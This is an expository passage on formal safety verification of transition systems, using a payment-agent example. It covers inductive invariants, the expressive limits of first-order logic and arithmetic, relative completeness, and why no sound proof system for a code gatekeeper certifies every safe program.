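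This matters when verifying a protocol for an arbitrary number of processes. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) discusses systems in which every finite instance is safe but some infinite instance is not. A first-order solver may then report a violation that no real system could produce. The paper proposes showing that each instance larger than some size k can be simulated by a smaller one, which amounts to induction on the number of processes. If all instances up to size k are safe, then every finite instance is safe. The result does not extend to infinite instances, which the engineer does not need to verify.

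The word "reachable" also has two meanings in this literature. So far it has described a state that a finite chain of steps leads to. Hashimoto and colleagues also call a whole model reachable when every element has a name built from the given symbols. *Generated* is a less confusing word for this. The whole numbers are generated from 0 and "add 1", because every number has a name such as 0 + 1 + 1 + 1.

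For the payment agent, the two ideas are nearly the same. Let *start* name the state (0, 0, 0), and treat "approve" and "pay" as functions on states, with "pay" changing nothing when t is 0. Then pay(approve(start)) names (1, 0, 1). Each name describes a finite sequence of steps from *start*, so a state has a name exactly when it is reachable. The set of reachable triples is therefore generated, but the set of all triples is not, because the unreachable state (0, 0, 1) has no name.

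No set of first-order sentences is true in exactly the generated models, which are those where every element has a name. Suppose some set T were. Add a new symbol d and the sentences "d ≠ start", "d ≠ approve(start)", "d ≠ pay(approve(start))" and so on, one for each name. The set of reachable triples satisfies T, and because it is infinite, it also satisfies any finite number of the new sentences if d stands for a triple they do not mention. By compactness, some model satisfies T and all the new sentences together. In that model, d stands for an element with no name in the original language, which contradicts the assumption about T.

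First-order axioms cannot express reachability by steps or generation, for the same reason. "Some finite chain leads to y" and "some name denotes y" are both infinite disjunctions, with one case for each chain or name, and by compactness there is a model with a y that satisfies none of the cases. For generation, the axioms cannot express the opposite property either, that some element has no name. The ordinary numbers satisfy the same first-order sentences about arithmetic as the model with c, even though every ordinary number has a name and c does not.

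| Property | Single sentence? | Infinite set of sentences? |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe state is reachable | No | Yes |
| Some unsafe state is reachable | No | No |
| There are infinitely many elements | No | Yes |
| There are finitely many elements | No | No |
| Every element has a name | No | No |
| Some element has no name | No | No |

Hashimoto and colleagues' logic has a built-in star, so it can express finiteness and generation with finitely many axioms. But *Model-Theoretic Forcing in Transition Algebra*, by Hashimoto and Găină, shows that with the star, every form of compactness fails.

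### No complete list of axioms for the star

First-order axioms cannot force R to be the real Step∗, but it would be enough for a verifier if they implied every first-order sentence that is true whenever R is the real Step∗. Extra models would remain, but none of them would be rogue. Lev-Ami, Immerman and colleagues prove in *Simulating reachability using first-order logic* that no *recursively enumerable* set of true axioms (one whose members an algorithm can list) achieves this. Without that restriction, one could take all the desired sentences as axioms, but nobody would have a way to recognise an axiom.

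The proof turns Turing machines into sentences, using a construction from *The Boundary Between Decidability and Undecidability for Transitive Closure Logics* (Immerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2004). The intermediate step is a tiling problem, which asks whether tiles of given types can fill some rectangle, of any size, while obeying rules about which tiles may be neighbours. One type must appear in the top left corner and another in the bottom right.

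1. For a machine M, design tiles that each show one cell of the tape at one moment, along with M's internal state if M is reading that cell. Each row then represents the tape at a moment, and the rules about neighbours make each row follow from the one above. The bottom right tile signals that M has halted. A correctly filled rectangle exists exactly when M halts.
2. Write a sentence ψ that describes such a rectangle. Its elements are the positions in the rectangle, and a and d name the top left and bottom right corners. A path of edges winds through the rectangle like a snake, going right along one row and left along the next. First-order conditions keep the rows aligned and check every pair of neighbours.
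3. Include in ψ the condition R(a, d), which requires a path from a to d. If R is the real transitive closure of the edge relation, that path is finite, so M reaches its halting state after finitely many steps. If R were an arbitrary relation, d could lie at infinite distance from a, and a machine that runs for ever might satisfy ψ too.
4. It follows that "not ψ" is true in every structure with the real closure exactly when M never halts.
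5. Suppose an algorithm could list a set of true axioms that implied all such sentences. Then one could run M while also listing everything the axioms prove, and wait for M to halt or for "not ψ" to appear. As in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, this would solve the halting problem.

That theorem kept the machine's run finite by excluding infinite structures, whereas here the star keeps it finite. A single edge relation, its closure, two names and some yes-or-no properties of positions are enough.

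The problem gets worse with slightly more vocabulary. Lev-Ami and colleagues cite Arnon Avron's result that a finite list of axioms using the star, "add 1" and addition has the ordinary numbers as its only model, and that the same language can define multiplication. A complete set of axioms for the star would therefore settle every question of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths. A complete set of axioms therefore could not be defined in arithmetic either, so no algorithm could list it.

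### What partial axioms can still prove

If a true sentence only asserts that paths exist, and never denies it, one half of the first-step axiom is enough to prove it: R(x, y) holds if x = y, or if some step leads from x to a state z with R(z, y). For example, a proof that R leads from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1) follows the steps approve, approve, pay. A safety claim is harder to prove because it denies that a path exists.

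Immerman and colleagues found a similar divide when they asked whether an algorithm can decide if a formula has a model. An algorithm can decide this for formulas that place conditions on all elements, use names but no function symbols, and mention paths only to deny them, because deleting every unnamed element from a model creates no new path and leaves a model no larger than the formula. If the formula may assert even one path, no algorithm can decide every case. Looking for a counterexample to a safety claim requires asserting a path from a start state to an unsafe state.

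Lev-Ami and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small example. Four elements form two separate cycles, 1 ⇄ 2 and 3 ⇄ 4, and R relates all sixteen pairs. The first-step and last-step axioms both hold, even though no path connects the cycles. To exclude such cases, they add a principle of induction, which they also formulate as an axiom called NoExit. Under NoExit, if no step leads out of a class A of states, then R does not lead out of A either. There is one such axiom for every first-order formula that defines a class.

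For the payment agent, let A be the set of states where t + p = a. No step leads out of A, even when the counters can take values such as c. The state (0, 0, 0) is in A and (c, 0, c + 1) is not, so this one axiom excludes the rogue relation R.

An algorithm can list all the induction axioms, so they cannot be complete. Together with the first-step axiom, however, they force R to be the real closure in any *finite* model. If only k elements are reachable from x, a formula can pick them out one by one, and NoExit then prevents R from leading anywhere else. The axioms are also complete for finite strings of symbols, meaning they prove every first-order sentence true of all such strings when R is the real closure of "next position". Lev-Ami and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of trees.

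In 1983 Greg Nelson proposed axioms for paths in which each element has at most one successor, and asked whether they were complete. Lev-Ami and colleagues use the axioms above to show that Nelson's are incomplete. Their counterexample is the whole numbers with an additional point ∞. Each number has an edge to the next and no edge touches ∞, yet R relates every number to ∞. All of Nelson's axioms hold in this structure, but NoExit fails for the class of ordinary numbers.

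Lev-Ami and colleagues tested their method on three small programs, using SPASS, an automatic first-order prover. One program reverses a linked list, another joins two lists, and the third is the part of a garbage collector that marks every object still in use. A programmer supplied the condition that each loop preserves, and SPASS proved the rest. ESC/Java, an earlier checker for Java programs, had failed on the garbage collector. The proof of the garbage collector's final condition needed only one instance of NoExit. That instance shows that no path leads from a marked object to an unmarked one, because no marked object points directly to an unmarked one.

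The list reversal needed fourteen instances of NoExit and two related axioms, so a person or program has to choose suitable classes. The number of candidates grows doubly exponentially with the number of basic classes, too fast to give SPASS all of them. Lev-Ami and colleagues wrote a program that tries simple classes first and limits SPASS's time on each attempt, because SPASS may run forever on a statement that does not follow from the axioms. The program can therefore miss an axiom that would have completed the proof.

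## The payment agent certified by an inductive invariant

The equation t + p = a summarised the capped agent's 66 states and defined the class of states that ruled out the rogue relation R. It also certifies the payment agent without a cap. An inductive invariant must pass three tests: it holds in every start state (the start test), every step preserves it (the step test), and no unsafe state satisfies it (the safety test).

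These tests imply the safety claim. In any chain of steps s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ from a start state, s₀ satisfies the condition by the start test. Then s₁ satisfies it by the step test, as does each later state up to sₙ. So sₙ is not unsafe, by the safety test. The argument holds for every n, so it covers runs of every length.

For the payment agent, the tests take four lines of arithmetic:

- At the start, 0 + 0 = 0.
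- "Approve" adds 1 to t and to a. If t + p = a, then (t + 1) + p = a + 1.
- "Pay" moves 1 from t to p. If t + p = a, then (t − 1) + (p + 1) = a.
- Since t is never negative, t + p = a implies p ≤ a.

This completes the certificate. The faulty agent from the first section does not pass all three tests with this condition, because its "pay" step raises p without lowering t, so t + p no longer equals a. No other condition would work either, since passing all three tests would prove that an unsafe agent is safe.

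*TREBL* (Schewe, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025) states the same method as two rules for Event-B. This modelling language describes a system as a set of events, each with a guard that determines when it can occur. The first rule derives "φ always holds" from the start and step tests for φ. The second derives "ψ always holds" from "φ always holds" if φ implies ψ. For the payment agent, φ is t + p = a and ψ is p ≤ a.

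### True but not inductive

The condition the company wants to verify, p ≤ a, cannot serve as the inductive invariant because it fails the step test, although it is true in every reachable state and passes the start and safety tests. In the state with a = 3, t = 1 and p = 3, payments do not exceed approvals, but "pay" raises p to 4 while a stays at 3.

The agent can never reach that state, because its used and unused approvals would add up to 4 when the manager has granted only 3. The step test still applies to every state that satisfies the condition, reachable or not. Schewe and colleagues explain that Event-B and similar methods include unreachable states because whether a state is reachable is undecidable in general, so nobody can restrict the test to reachable ones.

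A failed step test therefore does not show that an agent is unsafe. It produces a *counterexample to induction*, which is a pair of consecutive states where the first satisfies the condition and the second does not. If the first state is unreachable, the remedy is to strengthen the condition to exclude it.

A computer can do this mechanically by excluding every state from which one step leads to a violation, then every state from which two steps do, and so on. For the payment agent, one round adds the requirement that p + 1 ≤ a whenever t is at least 1. This excludes (3, 1, 3) but not (4, 2, 3), from which two payments lead to (4, 0, 5). After k rounds the condition is

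p + min(t, k) ≤ a,

where min(t, k) is the smaller of t and k. Every round excludes new states, so the process never ends. A person who looks at the first few rounds will probably guess the pattern and try p + t ≤ a, which passes all three tests.

This gives the payment agent two invariants, p + t ≤ a and p + t = a. The inequality is the weakest, because an agent with p + t > a could use all its remaining approvals and reach an unsafe state. The equation is the strongest, because it holds only in reachable states. Every other invariant lies between them in strength, so a certificate need not describe the reachable states exactly.

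### A set in place of a chain

No first-order formula defines reachability in every structure, and the certificate above does not contain one. It relies on a different description of the unreachable states:

A state y is unreachable exactly when some set of states contains every start state, is closed under steps, and does not contain y.

If such a set exists, no chain of steps from a start state ever leaves it, so no chain ends in y. Conversely, if y is unreachable, the set of all reachable states has the required properties. Blass and Gurevich make the same observation about program loops in *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*: a suitable invariant always exists as a set, whether or not anyone can write it down.

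The words "some set" quantify over sets, which first-order logic cannot do. But a certificate names a particular set, and one example is enough to show that such a set exists. Replacing the unknown set with the condition t + p = a turns the three tests into ordinary first-order sentences about a single state or a single step. The general argument that the tests are sufficient uses induction on the number of steps, and someone checking a certificate for a particular agent does not need to repeat it.

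### Finding an invariant

For simple agents, algebra can replace guesswork. Suppose the invariant has the form

αa + βt + γp = δ

with unknown coefficients. The start state (0, 0, 0) requires δ = 0. "Approve" raises a and t by 1, so the left side stays the same only if α + β = 0. "Pay" lowers t by 1 and raises p by 1, so γ = β. The solution, apart from multiples, is a − t − p = 0. The method works as long as some invariant has the chosen form, and it finds nothing otherwise.

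Larger systems need more than one equation. Rusu, Grimaud and Hauspie (2018) verified the design of a security hypervisor in *Proving Partial-Correctness and Invariance Properties of Transition-System Models*. The hypervisor inspects machine code before the processor runs it with full privileges. When it finds a risky instruction, or a jump whose target it can't predict, it replaces the instruction with a trap that returns control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor plays much the same role as the software that rejects the payment agent's requests when t is 0.

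The model has 17 kinds of step, and the code under inspection can be of any length. Rusu and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Coq that no risky instruction ever reaches the processor without inspection. They also proved that whenever the code finishes, it has the same effect as it would without the hypervisor. The invariant for the second theorem combines 30 conditions, 23 of which came from the first proof. The case study took about two person-months, most of it spent on invariants. It covers the hypervisor's algorithm but not its implementation.

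Strengthening an invariant by hand can become repetitive, because each new condition changes the invariant and the naive approach is to prove the step test again for all the old conditions. Rusu and colleagues avoid this by proving conditions relative to one another. If every step from a state that satisfies both P and L ends in a state that satisfies P, and L passes the step test on its own, then "P and L" passes the step test. For the payment agent, P could be p ≤ a and L could be t + p = a. "Pay" requires t to be at least 1, so L implies that p + 1 ≤ a before the payment, and P still holds afterwards. Any further proof work concerns only L.

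Ivy, a tool that Padon and colleagues introduced in 2016 for verifying distributed protocols, lets users strengthen an invariant interactively. It draws the counterexample to induction as a diagram, and the user picks out the features that make the first state unreachable. Users write their conditions in a restricted part of first-order logic, where the solver always finishes and a failed test always has a finite counterexample.

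Without such restrictions, a solver may search forever. The only structures that satisfy the axioms but violate a condition may be infinite, like the rogue models of the payment agent, and they can block the proof even when the condition is true of the real system. In 2024 Elad, Padon and Shoham showed how to describe some of these infinite structures finitely and search for them automatically. The user can then see what the axioms fail to exclude and add the missing axiom.

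### When the language is too weak

We can name a set in a language only if the language has a formula for it. Suppose the language has only the symbols 0, "add 1" and <, plus the usual logical vocabulary. We can describe the payment agent in this language, because each step changes counters by 1, "pay" requires 0 < t, and a state is unsafe when a < p. But no formula in the language expresses an inductive invariant for the agent.

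Let N be a large even number, and compare two states, written in the order (a, t, p):

X = (3N, 2N, N)

Y = (3N, 2.5N, N)

X is reachable, since 2N + N = 3N, so every invariant must be true of X. From Y, the agent can reach an unsafe state by making 2.5N payments, which brings the total to 3.5N against 3N approvals. Every invariant must therefore be false of Y, because the step test would otherwise require the invariant to be true of that unsafe state.

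But no formula in this language separates X from Y for every N. A formula can express "t is at least 3 more than p" by adding 1 three times, and with quantifiers it can express somewhat larger gaps. Each formula, though, has a limit K beyond which the exact size of a gap doesn't affect whether the formula is true. This follows from *quantifier elimination*, a procedure that rewrites any formula of this language as a combination of simple comparisons such as p + 1 + 1 + 1 < t. The numbers 0, p, t and a come in the same order in both states, with gaps of N, N and N in X, and N, 1.5N and 0.5N in Y. Once N is greater than 2K, all these gaps exceed K, so the formula is true of both states or false of both.

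Adding the symbol + solves the problem, since t + p = a is then a formula. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is called *Presburger arithmetic*, and an algorithm can decide whether any sentence in it is true. A computer can therefore run all three tests for the payment agent without help.

Other agents need more, such as one that deposits 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on into an account, and at some point starts to withdraw these amounts in reverse order. Its state records the phase (deposit or withdrawal), the number n of deposits still in the account, and the balance x. It makes a withdrawal only if the balance covers it. A state is unsafe if the agent is in the withdrawal phase and n is 0 but x is not, since the account would then hold money that nobody can explain.

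The first n odd numbers add up to n², so the agent is safe, and x = n² is an invariant for both phases. Addition is enough to describe the agent, because deposit number n is n + n − 1. But no formula with addition alone is an invariant for it:

1. In the deposit phase, an invariant must hold when x = n², since the agent can reach that state.
2. It must fail when x > n², because after n withdrawals there would be money left over.
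3. So for each n, the largest x that satisfies the invariant is n². An invariant written with addition alone would therefore give a definition of squaring.
4. Squaring gives multiplication, because (m + n)² − m² − n² = 2mn. Presburger arithmetic could then express all of ordinary arithmetic, whose truths no algorithm can decide, although an algorithm decides Presburger arithmetic.

*Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* (Cook, 1978) gives a more general reason. For any set of numbers that an algorithm can list, there is a program with loops, using addition alone, whose possible results are exactly that set. Some of these sets are undecidable, so no Presburger formula can define them, because every set that such a formula defines is decidable.

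Blass and Gurevich found that even a very simple program can require an undecidable invariant. Their program is a single loop with three variables that start at 0. Its only operations on numbers are adding 1, doubling, and halving with any remainder dropped. The loop never ends, so the program is a safe transition system if we count ending as unsafe. But every invariant that certifies its safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide which states satisfy it.

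Blass and Gurevich's proof starts from a rule f that turns strings of symbols into other strings. They construct f so that applying it repeatedly to an initial string produces exactly the sentences that Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, can prove. They also ensure that f eventually leads from a string to a certain final string exactly when the starting string is a sentence that Peano arithmetic can refute. An invariant that keeps the system away from the final string must therefore contain all the provable sentences and none of the refutable ones. Logicians already knew that no decidable set does this. Blass and Gurevich then convert f into a Turing machine, and the machine into arithmetic on three numbers.

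A certificate can use an undecidable invariant because the checker only has to verify the proofs of the three tests, not decide whether particular states satisfy the invariant. Blass and Gurevich point out that a formula with both addition and multiplication can express a suitable invariant for their program.

### Coding runs as numbers

Multiplication makes such a difference because it lets a few numbers represent a whole run. Gödel's β function encodes a sequence using two numbers, c and d. The entry at position i is the remainder when c is divided by 1 + (i + 1)d.

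If the payment agent approves once and then pays, its state goes from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1). With d = 2, the divisors for the three positions are 3, 5 and 7. The numbers 36, 21 and 15 store the histories of the three counters as remainders.

| Counter | Code | Remainder on division by 3 | by 5 | by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 36 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| t | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| p | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

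Each column of remainders is one state of the run. The same method works for longer runs but needs larger numbers. For any finite sequence, we can choose d so that the divisors are large enough and no two share a factor, and the Chinese remainder theorem then guarantees that a code exists.

A formula can express "r is the remainder when c is divided by m" as "r < m, and there is a q such that c = q × m + r". This leads to a formula Reach(a, t, p), which holds when there are numbers n, d, c₁, c₂ and c₃ such that

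- the remainders at position 0 give the start state,
- the remainders at position n give (a, t, p), and
- for every i below n, the state at position i + 1 can follow the state at position i.

On the ordinary whole numbers, Reach is true of exactly the reachable states. The same construction works for any program because arithmetic can describe every program's steps. If the program is safe, Reach is an inductive invariant for it. Reach holds at the start because a run of zero steps reaches the starting state, and each step preserves it because a coded run can be extended by one more state. It excludes the unsafe states because the program never reaches them.

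So every safe program has an invariant in the language of addition and multiplication. But this invariant, Reach, makes the proof no easier, because its safety test requires that no coded run end in an unsafe state, which is the original safety claim translated into arithmetic. The equation t + p = a is a better invariant because its tests are much simpler than the claim they establish.

### Relative completeness

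Cook used a similar idea to prove a completeness theorem for Hoare logic. He distinguished two ways such a system can fail to prove a true statement about a program. The language may have no formula for the invariant a loop needs, or the proof system may be unable to prove facts about numbers that the proof depends on.

Cook excluded the first problem by requiring the language to be *expressive*, meaning that for every starting condition and every program, some formula describes exactly the possible final states. Whole numbers with addition and multiplication meet this requirement, but some structures do not. *Recursive assertions are not enough* cites an example by Wand in which no first-order formula defines the intermediate conditions that a proof needs.

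Expressiveness provides formulas for final states, but a loop invariant has to cover all the states between one pass and the next. Suppose the loop is "while R, do A", and y stands for its variables. Cook adds new variables z that the loop never changes, and considers the loop "while R and y ≠ z, do A". This loop stops early if y takes the values stored in z, so every intermediate state of the original loop is a final state of the new loop for some choice of z. Since the language is expressive, it has a formula for those final states, and putting "there exists z" in front of it gives the invariant.

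Cook's theorem avoids the second problem by assuming that whoever writes the proof can use every true sentence of the assertion language, as if an oracle supplied them. Given the oracle, Hoare's rules prove every true statement of the form "if P holds before the program runs and the program finishes, then Q holds afterwards". Logicians call this *relative completeness*. It shows that no rules about programs are missing, but no actual checker has such an oracle.

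Hoare logic also needs a separate set of rules for each programming language. In *All-Path Reachability Logic*, Ștefănescu, Ciobâcă and colleagues (2019) replace these with eight rules that work for any language whose execution steps have been formally defined. A claim in their logic has the form φ ⇒ φ′, which means that every terminating run from a state satisfying φ passes through a state satisfying φ′.

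The rule for repetition, called Circularity, lets a proof assume the claim being proved, but only after the proof has taken at least one step. Without this restriction, any claim could be proved by assuming it. The restriction means that a proof about a run of n steps uses the claim only for a run of at most n − 1 steps, so the reasoning must end. Cyclic proofs rely on a similar safeguard.

Applied directly to the payment agent, these claims would be worthless. "Approve" is always possible, so no run terminates, and every claim about terminating runs is true by default. One remedy is to add a "stop" step that can end the run in any state and leaves the counters unchanged. The claim to prove is then

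(t + p = a) ⇒ (stopped, and p ≤ a).

If a step from a state with t + p = a is "approve" or "pay", the equation still holds, and Circularity covers the rest of the run. If the step is "stop", then p ≤ a and the proof is finished. The left side of the claim is the familiar invariant, and Circularity replaces the induction. Ștefănescu and colleagues mention a related extension for distributed systems that never terminate, which adds a step from every state to a new end state.

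They also prove relative completeness once for all languages, rather than for each one separately. Their proof uses the β function to encode runs, so it requires that numbers can represent the program's states. It also requires an oracle for all first-order truths about those states. Coq has checked the proof that the rules are sound.

Schewe and colleagues use "relative" in another sense. Their theorem matters most for liveness properties, where a proof needs a *variant*, a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever. One of their examples is a buffer with room for N items. A producer adds items, and a consumer requests an item and later removes one. Let buf be the number of items, and let req be 1 while a request is waiting and 0 otherwise. The variant is

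N + 1 − buf + 2 × req.

While a request is waiting, adding an item lowers the variant by 1. Fulfilling the request removes an item, which raises the variant by 1, but it also changes req from 1 to 0, which lowers the variant by 2. Either event therefore lowers the variant by 1 overall, so the request cannot wait forever.

Some models lack the variables needed to define a variant. Schewe and colleagues prove that one can always add suitable variables while preserving the original runs, and their completeness result depends on this addition. For safety, they assume that the user has already included every necessary condition in the model's invariant. Their theorem therefore does not help a user who has written p ≤ a to find the missing condition t + p = a.

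### One structure or all models

Relative completeness does not conflict with the compactness proofs, because they concern every structure, while Cook's theorem concerns truth in one structure chosen in advance. A proof from axioms has to hold in every model of those axioms. In a model that contains c, the number greater than every ordinary one, Reach may accept a "run" of c steps that ends in an unsafe state. If it does, the safety test for Reach is false in that model, so no sound proof can derive the test from those axioms, even though it is true of the ordinary numbers and Cook's oracle would supply it at once.

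This does not affect the payment agent, because its four lines of arithmetic use only elementary facts about addition and order, which hold for c as well as for 3. But Cook also proves that if any system of axioms with checkable proofs replaces the oracle, some true statement about a program has no proof.

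## Safe programs that every sound proof system must miss

Cook's result means that any system with checkable proofs leaves some true statements about programs unproved. Some of these are safety claims, and for a given system one can write a safe program that the system cannot prove safe. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) constructs such a program for a gatekeeper that screens code written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper can read each program and run it with no time limit, and it admits the program only if it finds a certificate of safety.

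These programs are simple transition systems, with one start state for each input and at most one successor for each state. The language can express any computation, and programs have unlimited time and memory. One operation, such as an unapproved payment, is forbidden, and a program is unsafe if it ever performs it.

Pérez-Acle calls the gatekeeper's proof system a *rulebook*. It has a checker that takes a program and a proposed certificate, always stops, and answers yes or no. The rulebook covers a program if some certificate, of any length, passes. An algorithm can list the programs that a rulebook covers by trying every pair of program and certificate, so these programs form a recursively enumerable set. Conversely, every recursively enumerable set of programs has a rulebook, in which each program's certificate is the number of steps the listing algorithm takes to reach it. So a rulebook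 that covers exactly the safe programs exists only if some algorithm can list them.

### Violations can be confirmed, safety cannot

Unsafe programs are easy to list because a step count can certify that a program is unsafe. The checker runs the program for that many steps and looks for the forbidden operation.

For safe programs, take any Turing machine M and any input w, and write this program:

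1. Simulate M on w.
2. If the simulation halts, perform the forbidden operation.

The program is safe exactly when M never halts on w. As in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a sound proof system that could prove every safe program safe could be used to solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

Pérez-Acle also considers two rules for which neither side has an exact rulebook. *Confidentiality* requires a program to publish the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. Here is a program whose leak nobody can confirm in general. If the secret is 0, it publishes a 0 at once. If the secret is 1, it simulates M and publishes a 0 only when M halts. If M never halts, the two sequences differ, but an observer who has seen nothing from the second run can't tell whether it is leaking or merely slow. (This observer ignores timing. Pérez-Acle notes that a different observer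 could change the result.)

*Response* requires a program to eventually answer every input. One program answers input n unless M halts within n steps, in which case it loops forever. It answers every input exactly when M never halts, so a rulebook for responsive programs would again solve the halting problem. A rulebook for unresponsive programs would solve it too, because a program that ignores its input and answers only once M halts is unresponsive exactly when M never halts.

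### What evidence can establish

Pérez-Acle proves a theorem about rules that judge programs only by their visible behaviour, meaning the values they publish, the forbidden operations they perform and the answers they return. A *finite record* describes what a program has visibly done so far on finitely many inputs. The set of programs that satisfy such a rule has an exact rulebook if and only if an algorithm can list finite records such that a program belongs to the set exactly when its behaviour includes at least one listed record.

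Such a set has two features. Adding behaviour to a program never removes it from the set, and a finite part of each member's behaviour is enough to show that it belongs. The set of programs that perform the forbidden operation has both features. The set of programs that never perform it lacks the first, because a program that does nothing is safe, but one that does nothing for an hour and then makes an unapproved payment is not. The set of programs that answer every input lacks the second, because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

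The proof uses the halting problem again. Suppose p is in the set, and q does everything p does and then something more that takes it out of the set. We can then build a program that behaves like p while simulating M in the background, and continues like q if M halts. This program is in the set exactly when M never halts, so the set can't have an exact rulebook. For the second feature, the program behaves like p but stops producing output if M halts.

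Every rule that permits some programs and forbids others must either permit or forbid the program that never does anything visible. No proof system can certify all the programs on the same side as this silent program and no others. That side is the permitted one for safety and the forbidden one for response.

Alpern and Schneider defined safety properties as those that a finite beginning of a run can refute. Pérez-Acle's theorem is about what a finite record can establish about a program, rather than about a single run. The practical advice is to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This can work for "shows an approval before making its first payment", if the program must make a payment to comply, but not for "shows an approval before every payment", which rules out unapproved payments forever.

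### A program that searches for its own certificate

The halting argument shows that a sound rulebook misses some safe program, and Pérez-Acle also constructs one. Given a rulebook A, let q be this program:

1. Go through all possible certificates, one at a time.
2. Use A's checker to test whether the certificate establishes that q is safe.
3. If a certificate passes, perform the forbidden operation.

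Kleene's recursion theorem implies that a program can refer to its own code in this way, and that some programs can print their own source.

Suppose A had a certificate for q. Then q would eventually find it and perform the forbidden operation, so A would have certified an unsafe program, which a sound rulebook never does. So no certificate exists, and q searches forever without performing the forbidden operation. Therefore q is safe, but A cannot certify it.

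The program q consists of A's checker and some fixed extra code. If the checker is n bits long, q's length differs from n by at most a constant that doesn't depend on A. Adding rules to A therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers, one of which accepts any program whose text doesn't contain the forbidden operation. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the extra code added 938 to 949 characters. No checker certified its own q, and every q stayed safe for the 100,000 steps tested. The test shows that the construction is practical, but only the argument above shows that q stays safe after step 100,000.

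Anyone who trusts A can add "q is safe" as a new rule. The new rulebook is still sound and covers q, but it has its own checker, so it misses another safe program, q′. Every sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, they could all be added as rules, leaving none missed.

The argument that q is safe is a short proof with "A is sound" as a premise. If A could prove its own soundness and carry out the rest of the argument, it would certify q and therefore be unsound. Someone reasoning outside A who accepts the premise can still conclude that q is safe.

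A gatekeeper loses nothing by rejecting q, because q does no useful work. The theorem guarantees that a sound rulebook misses some safe programs of about its own size, but it leaves open whether anyone would want to run any of them.

### Two programs tied to mathematics

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can search for two primes that add up to 4, then 6, then 8 and so on, and perform the forbidden operation if it reaches a number with no such pair. This program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

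The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Computers had found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. In Pérez-Acle's own test, the program ran for a million steps, past the number 2,000,000, without misbehaving. A control program looked for a square of at least one million, and misbehaved at step 1,001. Testing can therefore refute a conjecture that has a small counterexample, but it can't prove a true one.

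A weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture has been proved. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, describes an AI proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Every prime qualifies, but so do 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3). The mathematician Alexander Mangerel had proved this in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The AI proof needs neither condition, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. So a program that misbehaves only if it finds a counterexample to the weaker statement now has a certificate.

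The Riemann hypothesis is another example. It is equivalent to an inequality that a program can test for each whole number in turn, so a program that misbehaves if the inequality fails is safe exactly when the hypothesis is true. Nobody could certify that program until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the help of the AI model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

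A certificate of this kind is useful only if it proves the right statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, and all six checking programs accepted a proof of it. The proof was valid but would not certify the Goldbach program, because the misleading version replaced an exact equation with a subtraction. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. That solution was wrong for all but one of the 999,998 even numbers tested.

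The second program searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the axioms of set theory from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. It lists every proof from these axioms and performs the forbidden operation if one of them ends in a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The program is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent, which almost all mathematicians believe it is. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this program is safe.

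These programs can be small. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a 7,910-state Turing machine that runs forever if a stronger theory than ZFC is consistent, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Stefan O'Rear then designed a machine that searches directly for a contradiction in set theory, and Johannes Riebel's 2023 version has 745 states. Its tape uses two symbols, so it needs at most 1,490 instructions. Others have since built smaller machines.

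If ZFC can't prove that the payment agent's program is safe, then by Gödel's completeness theorem ZFC has a model in which the program reaches an unsafe state. It gets there after a number of steps that is finite in the model but greater than every ordinary natural number, so no real run ever reaches that state.

### Not proved yet, or not provable here?

The Goldbach program has no known certificate, but nobody has shown that one can't exist. Someone may still find a proof, perhaps from axioms much weaker than ZFC. An engineer whose proof attempt has failed is usually in the same position, and the cause is more often a missing invariant than a limit of logic.

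The ZFC program is different, because ZFC will never certify it unless ZFC is inconsistent. But adding an axiom that a sufficiently large infinite set, called an inaccessible cardinal, exists gives a stronger theory that proves ZFC consistent and so certifies the program. People who accept that certificate must also accept the extra axiom. Logicians can repeat the process with successively stronger theories.

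There is no safe program that every sound proof system misses. For any safe program, one can take "this program is safe" as an axiom, and the resulting system is sound and can prove the program safe. This is useless to someone who doesn't already know that the program is safe. Pérez-Acle's theorem is that every sound system misses some safe program, and which program it misses depends on the system.

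| Program | Status of its safety claim | What would certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach program | Not proved yet | A proof of the conjecture |
| ZFC program | Unprovable in ZFC, if ZFC is consistent | A stronger theory that proves ZFC consistent |
| q, built from rulebook A | Unprovable in A, if A is sound | A system that assumes A is sound |

A proof that Peano arithmetic can't refute Goldbach's conjecture would also show that the Goldbach program is safe. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation in Peano arithmetic confirms it. So if Peano arithmetic can't refute the conjecture, there is no counterexample. The proof would then be a safety certificate in whatever stronger system it used.

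### Step limits and memory limits

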